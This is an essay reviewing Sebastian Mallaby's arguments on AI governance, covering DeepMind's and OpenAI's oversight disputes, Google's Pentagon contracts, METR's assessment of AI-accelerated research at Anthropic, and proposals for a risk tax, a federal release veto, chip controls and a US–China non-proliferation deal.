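The regulator found against the hospital, which was legally responsible for the data, and the sharing had begun before the reviewers started work. But the finding makes it hard to dismiss criticism of DeepMind Health as attention-seeking. DeepMind itself admitted that it had underestimated how complex the rules on patient data were. Unlike the reviewers, the regulator could investigate without an invitation and demand changes. In 2018 the reviewers pressed DeepMind to clarify its links with Alphabet. A few months later, Google announced that it would take over Streams, and the panel ended.

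Google's 2019 ethics council is weaker evidence still. Google announced the eight members on 26 March and dissolved the council on 4 April, after more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. James was the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council never met, so nobody found out how its members would have behaved, and it could only have given advice anyway. The episode mostly shows how hard it is for a company to choose overseers its own staff will accept.

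OpenAI's nonprofit board is the most useful of the three cases because it controlled the company. In November 2023, three outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but they gave the public hardly any details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

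Helen Toner's incentives give Mallaby some support. She was a director and a researcher at Georgetown University, and she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman had complained that the paper harmed the company. But the people with the most to gain financially brought Altman back. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Microsoft had invested billions. They defeated directors who held no shares, which is closer to the opposite of Mallaby's lesson.

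### OpenAI's fight over control in 2017

OpenAI had already been through a quarrel much like DeepMind's. Three months after Hassabis told staff about the global interest company, OpenAI's founders were arguing over how to turn their nonprofit into something that could raise billions. In emails from Musk's lawsuit, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of the new company, though he expected his share of the power to shrink as the board grew. Sutskever replied for himself and fellow founder Greg Brockman that the plan gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. He reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI partly because they feared Hassabis could become a dictator.

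Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and he left the board in February 2018. At both labs, the funder also wanted control, and neither quarrel had much to do with the incentives of outside overseers. OpenAI's founders could refuse because Musk didn't own it, but DeepMind's founders had already sold their company. OpenAI soon had the same problem again, since it took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and came to depend on Microsoft's computers.

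### Hassabis's seat at the table

Hassabis told Mallaby he had concluded that safety "isn't about governance structures", and that it does more good to have a say in decisions and be trusted by the others making them. As Mallaby explained it to Goldsmith, Hassabis thinks that if he is part of Google's team and understands the pressures on the company, he can speak up for safety when a hard decision comes. His colleagues would be more likely to listen if they trusted him than if he had spent years trying to get away from them.

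Hassabis has had at least one success. In 2023 he suggested to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that Britain host an international discussion of AI safety and invite China. Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park that November, and China attended. Hassabis never mentioned his part to Mallaby, who heard about it from Sunak's advisers. But he was influencing a government, which required no sacrifice from Google, and a famous scientist might have done the same from a university.

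Mallaby calls Hassabis's position a "flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world" because it amounts to asking everyone to trust him, though he thinks it may be the best comfort available. He also notes that Hassabis's laboratory has released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, even though Hassabis himself considers such models dangerous because nobody can control them after release. Mallaby suggests the word "hypocrisy" for this but then softens it, arguing that the race would go on without Hassabis.

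### The case for binding structures

Someone who favours binding oversight can accept all of Mallaby's facts and reject his conclusion. Alphabet never gave up any votes, the health reviewers could only publish, and Google's council could only advise. Their failure is no argument against giving overseers real power. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but no control over the staff's shares or Microsoft's computers, so the obvious remedy is to give overseers secure funding and computing power as well. The 2018 term sheet would have partly done this.

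Insiders have distorted incentives too. An executive who owns company stock has a far larger stake in a product launch than a reviewer has in a critical report. Drug regulators also make mistakes and worry about their reputations, but few people conclude that drug companies should approve their own medicines.

A rule also stays in force after the person who negotiated it leaves, while influence like Hassabis's lasts only as long as he keeps his job, keeps his colleagues' trust and doesn't change his mind. Because he uses that influence in private, outsiders can't tell whether he won an argument, lost it or never raised it.

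This case seems stronger to me than Mallaby allows, but it has a practical difficulty.

It does not explain how to make an owner sign. DeepMind's bargaining position was probably strongest in early 2014, when Facebook was also bidding for the company, and even then DeepMind got only a committee that Google could ignore.

### Weapons and the Pentagon

Military work is a good test of whether a seat at the table gave Hassabis influence, because his early position is on record. The 2014 sale terms barred military use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 he and Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google also pledged that year not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Roughly 4,000 employees had petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse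 drone footage, before Google made its pledge, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

Google dropped that promise in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post about the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. The same month he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. He may have argued against the change in private and lost, which would mean the seat gave him too little power. Or he may have come to agree with it, in which case people who had relied on his earlier views lacked the protection that a charter would have given them to some degree.

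In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". On the day it signed, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter opposing the deal. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that legal experts say the contract's safety clauses are not binding. Whatever Hassabis said in private, Google accepted weaker terms than OpenAI had. It agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, while OpenAI had kept full control of its safety systems.

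Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to use Hassabis's influence before the signing. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes sending him a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and it got no further before Google signed. Turner also asked Dean to threaten to resign. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, he guesses that Dean did not, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least some binding provisions. That is speculation, but it points to a weakness in Hassabis's approach, since a trusted insider's strongest threat is to resign, and carrying it out means losing the insider position.

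Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Its leaders, unlike DeepMind's, could refuse because no parent company could sign a deal on their behalf. Being independent did not guarantee that a company would refuse, since OpenAI and xAI also signed classified deals.

DeepMind's London staff have since asked for something close to the outside oversight Hassabis gave up on. In May 2026 they sought union recognition for about 1,000 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted independent ethics oversight and a return of the weapons pledge. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service.

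### From chief executive to chair

Hassabis moved from chief executive to chair on 5 August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over Gemini and frontier research. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not have the chief executive title. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the memos that Pichai and Hassabis addressed to staff. Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". He would work with Pichai on AGI strategy and advise Kavukcuoglu.

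In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the change moved power to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the laboratory's independence. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed this, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy and Hassabis would stay in London. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day.

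If Peers is right, Hassabis lost little in August, but he had less direct control beforehand than his title suggested. The change may suit his theory of influence, because being Alphabet's chief scientist gives him a role at the parent company and more time for governments. But he now advises the person who decides what happens to Gemini, and that person answers to Pichai. The 3-3-3 board would have given DeepMind three votes that Pichai could not take away by reorganising the company.

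Hassabis has kept speaking about AI's dangers. In October he said that governments needed to balance regulating AI against seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026). In November he discussed AI's risks and its uses in medicine with Hoffman, who had once offered $1 billion to help him leave Google. Mallaby has put his hopes in regulation instead, and said in September, in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), that "the sooner" it came, "the better".

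## What Mallaby wants governments to do

Mallaby looks to governments because he has given up on company oversight and on restraint by any single laboratory. In his July 2026 podcast for the Council on Foreign Relations, he says the laboratories are trapped and have come to see safety as beyond their authority. A government can slow every company in its territory at once. He thinks a slowdown would need the United States and China to agree, because both have powerful AI industries.

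In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The remedies that Ferguson (2026) quotes from him in *AIpocalypse Now* all need people outside Anthropic to take part. They include outside evaluators at every company that builds frontier models (the most capable models), common standards among companies in democracies and, where possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Mallaby's own position is close to this.

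### The AI trilemma

In *The AI Trilemma: How to Regulate a Revolutionary Technology*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026, Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum argue that regulating AI involves trade-offs because no government can fully achieve national, economic and societal security together. National security mostly means staying ahead of China, economic security means growth and innovation, and societal security means protecting the public from disruption, including job losses.

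A government can favour any two of these at the expense of the third. If it puts national and economic security first, it lets companies build as fast as they can and leaves the public exposed. As Mallaby describes it, the Trump administration undid Biden's safety measures in 2025 and wanted faster deployment, which fits this pairing. A government that prefers national and societal security keeps tight control over who builds and uses powerful models, and loses some innovation. One that wants economic and societal security can let useful AI spread under strict safety rules, but its laboratories give up some of their lead over China.

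Mallaby's trilemma is less strict than the best-known one in economics, which holds that a country cannot fix its exchange rate, let capital move freely and set its own interest rates all at once. He claims only that the goals of AI policy conflict "in certain respects". Some measures, such as better protection against the theft of models, would serve all three goals. The trilemma is a fair warning to politicians who promise everything, but it doesn't specify how much growth to give up for a given gain in safety.

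### Whether a singularity is near

The value of a lead over China depends a great deal on what happens once AI can build better AI. The singularity is a sudden intelligence explosion that would begin at that point, with each model writing the code for a stronger successor, and nobody could catch the first laboratory to get there. Anyone who believes this has reason to reject a safety rule that delays the leader by even a few months. Mallaby calls this belief the "singularity delusion" and thinks Anthropic holds it particularly strongly.

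Mallaby argues that adopting AI is slow and difficult, so a country that puts slightly weaker AI to work across its economy may do better than one whose laboratory keeps the best model on its own servers. A company that wants to use a powerful model must decide whether its customers have to consent to the use of their data, and who is liable if something goes wrong. Its departments will fight over how to adopt the model. Somebody also has to build data centres and supply them with power. In an interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, from July 2026, he recalls how long ago people promised driverless taxis everywhere. He admires China's efforts to put AI to work, such as the cameras and robots that Huawei uses to service the bullet trains between Shanghai and Beijing.

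These frictions slow a bank or an army much more than they slow an AI laboratory, where a singularity would start. A laboratory can use its own model on the day it finishes training, without any customer's permission. The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing researchers and studying internal data.

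METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace did double, that would mean Anthropic would have reached only 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

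Doubling the pace of progress is a large effect, but it isn't yet a singularity, in which each gain would raise the pace again. METR's comparison of benchmark scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic's own models but only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

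Mallaby's remarks have moved in the same direction. In July he said the world was "very close" to a frontier model that codes the next one, and mentioned Anthropic's projection that this would happen by the end of 2028. He would have preferred it to take ten years. In December he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Mind the Gaps* that if AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, held up, AI could do "pretty much anything" with enough specialised knowledge. He could still expect slow adoption, but "delusion" is now too strong for the belief that AI will soon speed up its own development.

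His friction argument also doesn't apply to criminals, who don't worry about liability or ask their customers to consent. This is awkward because Mallaby's main fear about AI is that criminals will use it almost at once.

### A tax, a data repository and a veto

The essay proposes a risk tax on frontier models, with a credit for laboratories that do more safety research. If the tax is 5 percent, a laboratory owes $50 million on a model that costs $1 billion. With a 25 percent credit, it can cancel that bill by spending an extra $200 million on safety research.

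The credit would cover only a quarter of the cost of extra safety research. A laboratory that does no extra research pays $50 million in tax. If it does $200 million of extra research, it pays no tax but ends up $150 million worse off than if it had done none. The credit would therefore attract only laboratories that were already willing to pay close to the full cost. A laboratory willing to spend $60 million of its own money could do $80 million of research with the credit, but one that saw no commercial value in the research would pay the tax and carry on.

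The tax would hardly slow anyone down. In July, Todd counted the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion, which is $50 million about every four and a half hours. Officials would also have to decide what counts as extra safety research, since much of the work that makes models reliable also makes them easier to sell. A much higher tax, or one that rose when a model failed safety tests, would have more effect. But being first is worth so much to a laboratory, by Mallaby's own account of the race, that a modest tax is unlikely to change its plans.

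Elbaum and Mallaby also want a national data repository. Large companies have more data than anyone else, so a public repository could help smaller firms and universities build useful systems. The proposal mainly addresses the economic side of the trilemma and would do little about dangerous models.

Their third proposal would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, a veto over dangerous releases. On the podcast Mallaby compares such a power to the regulation of aircraft and medicines. Companies would have to let a federal authority attack each frontier model in tests before its release. The authority would block a model that helped with, for example, building a bioweapon or taking over a dam to flood a city. He credits the Biden administration with seeing the danger early but faults it for settling for a voluntary scheme. To people who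 say that nobody can regulate software, he replies that companies train these models on huge clusters of chips, which are easy to find.

All this is harder than Mallaby suggests in calling it "perfectly simple". A drug company seeks approval for particular uses, but a frontier model has no fixed list of uses, and a model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a thief. Examiners would need to decide how much help is too much. A veto on releases would also not cover models that a laboratory keeps for itself, including those it uses to speed up its own research. *Mind the Gaps* describes a widening gap between these private models and the ones the public can use, so the omission matters more each year.

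Jack Goldsmith, a professor at Harvard Law School, raised a different worry with Mallaby, that a government with control over AI could use it for surveillance or to concentrate power in the presidency. Mallaby said he found this "very disturbing" and had little to add. He sees AI as a centralising technology, because whoever holds the data and the model can understand and control so much from one place. Amodei had raised the same problem when he refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans. A reviewing body would need some independence from the president, who could otherwise use its veto as leverage in disputes like that one.

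### Jobs

Mallaby doubts the most alarming forecasts about work. He contrasts Amodei's warning that AI could disrupt half of entry-level jobs within five years with the view of two economists, Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs and Natasha Sarin of Yale, who told him they expected unemployment of about 4.5 percent in three years. These forecasts conflict less than he suggests, because entry-level jobs are only part of the labour market and people who lose one job often find another.

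Mallaby wants governments to act even if the economists are right, because a small loss of jobs can have large political effects. By his figures, competition from China eliminated about 2 million jobs in the United States over twelve years, a small share of the total, but it helped turn American politics against open trade. He sees an early sign of the same reaction in the graduates who booed speakers for praising AI at this year's commencement ceremonies.

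Mallaby's remedies include investment accounts that would give young Americans shares in the leading AI companies. He also supports wage insurance, which pays laid-off workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. If it covered half the gap, a worker who went from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year. He would also shift taxes from labour to capital, so that companies replace people with machines slightly more slowly.

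Mallaby's own trilemma implies a downside to being a bit more pro-worker, though he says there is "no downside". Data centres are capital, so a heavier tax on capital would fall partly on spending that he says accounts for at least half of US growth. Being more pro-worker may well be worthwhile anyway, since the other two measures do little harm to innovation and the backlash he fears has already begun. In July, New York imposed a year-long moratorium on very large new data centres.

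### Chip controls and the visit to China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mallaby supported these controls in a long *Washington Post* essay in January 2023 because he thought they might keep China from building frontier AI. In March 2026 his Chinese publisher took him on an eight-day book tour of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. People there kept bringing up AI safety before he did, although former Biden officials had told him that the Chinese did not worry about it.

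He announced his change of mind in the *New York Times* in April. According to Newser's summary, *Op-Ed* (2026), he argued that Chinese companies had got around the controls by renting data centres abroad, combining older chips and quickly copying American advances, and that their models were only months behind. He proposed scrapping the controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and rogue states. In May he was more cautious, telling The Wire China that he would not give up the controls unilaterally but would offer to loosen them as an inducement in a negotiation.

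The trip offers little evidence about the Chinese government. Mallaby had about thirty conversations, mostly with academics and technology companies, and he acknowledges their limits. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in doing anything but accelerating. He can fairly claim that some influential Chinese people take safety seriously, which is enough to justify talks but not to predict how they would go.

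Chris McGuire, a CFR colleague who worked on the controls at the White House, thinks Mallaby is giving up on the controls too early. Frontier models need more computing power every year, so a shortage of chips should hurt China more over time. Chinese laboratories also rely on distillation, in which they query a rival's model millions of times and train their own to imitate the answers. If American companies release fewer of their best models, distillation becomes harder and the gap widens further.

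Mallaby replies that the gap would have to widen a lot to matter. In June he put it at eight months. Even at fifteen months, a dangerous American model would soon have a Chinese equivalent that anyone could download. Goldsmith pointed out that the controls were meant to slow China, not to stop it. Mallaby agreed, and said one could argue that a six-month lead was long enough for the United States to protect its own systems before China had the same tools. That is a good argument for keeping the controls until China offers something in exchange for lifting them, which is roughly the position Mallaby had reached by May.

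### A non-proliferation deal for AI

Mallaby's larger aim is a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. He says the Cold War posed two separate problems. Fear of retaliation restrained the superpowers, while inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with everyone else. He thinks American officials focus only on the rivalry with China and ignore the danger from criminals and terrorists. He even suggests that a stronger China might make war less likely, since the only country to use atomic bombs did so while no other country had them. But this is only one case, and deterrence works less well in cyberspace, where a victim may not know whom to retaliate against.

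Anthropic's Mythos model made the danger from criminals a practical problem. In April 2026 the Trump administration, which had opposed regulation, learned that Mythos could break into the systems that banks and the internet depend on. The treasury secretary wanted bank heads warned and the subject raised with Xi Jinping. Mallaby takes this as proof that even a government hostile to regulation will take control when the threat is concrete.

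He worries that a Chinese laboratory will reach the same level and publish an open-weight model. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot turn the model off. By contrast, when attackers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to steal data in Mexico, the companies cut them off.

In their February essay, Elbaum and Mallaby had argued that limits on open-weight models were impractical without a thaw between Washington and Beijing. If only the United States banned such models, they wrote, American developers such as Meta would lose business and criminals would download a Chinese model. The visit persuaded Mallaby that a thaw was worth attempting, and he came to see it as urgent because of Mythos.

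Under his plan, both governments would review models before release and end the release of open weights. Inspectors would track large chip clusters to see who was training what. Other countries could adapt American or Chinese models to their own languages and needs if they accepted the same rules. A country with a responsible safety institute would also get its own kill switch, which would ease the fear of depending on a foreign one.

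Goldsmith doubts such a treaty could work. Everyone knows roughly what a nuclear weapon is, but the same AI model can be used for both harmless and harmful work, and a treaty might have to cover chips, data, know-how and the models themselves. Inspectors would have to look deep inside private companies. He also thinks the danger is growing much too fast for diplomats to keep up.

Mallaby answers that giving up would be defeatist, and that chips are a good place to apply pressure because nearly all advanced computing outside China depends on American technology. Segal's figures in *The AI Balance of Power* support him. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 percent. A deal between the two countries could therefore cover most training of frontier models. It would do much less to control who runs a model after it has been released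 or stolen, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

Mallaby has no good answer to the objection that a treaty would take too long. By his own dates, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came twelve years after the nuclear inspectorate was set up in 1956, but he expects a Chinese equivalent of Mythos within months. A narrow agreement to withhold the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability would be quicker to write than a full treaty, and would avoid some of the problems with definitions that Goldsmith raises.

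The Wire China's interviewer asked whether a deal was necessary, since Beijing might restrict dangerous models for its own reasons. One Chinese chief executive had told Mallaby he was unsure how long his company could keep releasing open weights. Mallaby agreed that Beijing would probably restrict dangerous models at home, but said it might still let companies export them to destabilise the West.

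### What governments have done so far

In early May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said the administration was considering an executive order that would require AI models to be evaluated the way drugs are. By late June officials were still acting case by case. They told Anthropic to stop supplying Mythos to foreigners, and the company shut it off for everyone, while a comparable OpenAI model stayed on sale. Mallaby called this chaotic and arbitrary, and it gave other companies no rule to follow.

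Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in May, and early accounts were encouraging. A month later Mallaby met a senior administration official and came away with the impression that there was "zero thinking" about proliferation. In September he told Chatham House that this was "a moment of peril", and argued that Europe would have to follow America's lead on regulation. In December, in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but noted that this would still need American and Chinese support.

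In July the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that topped a popular coding benchmark. Faster, Please! judged it at least roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Mallaby thinks the American and Chinese governments will eventually reach a deal, perhaps after a crisis in which China holds back a dangerous model while the United States scrambles to negotiate. Any agreement would cover only later models, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.
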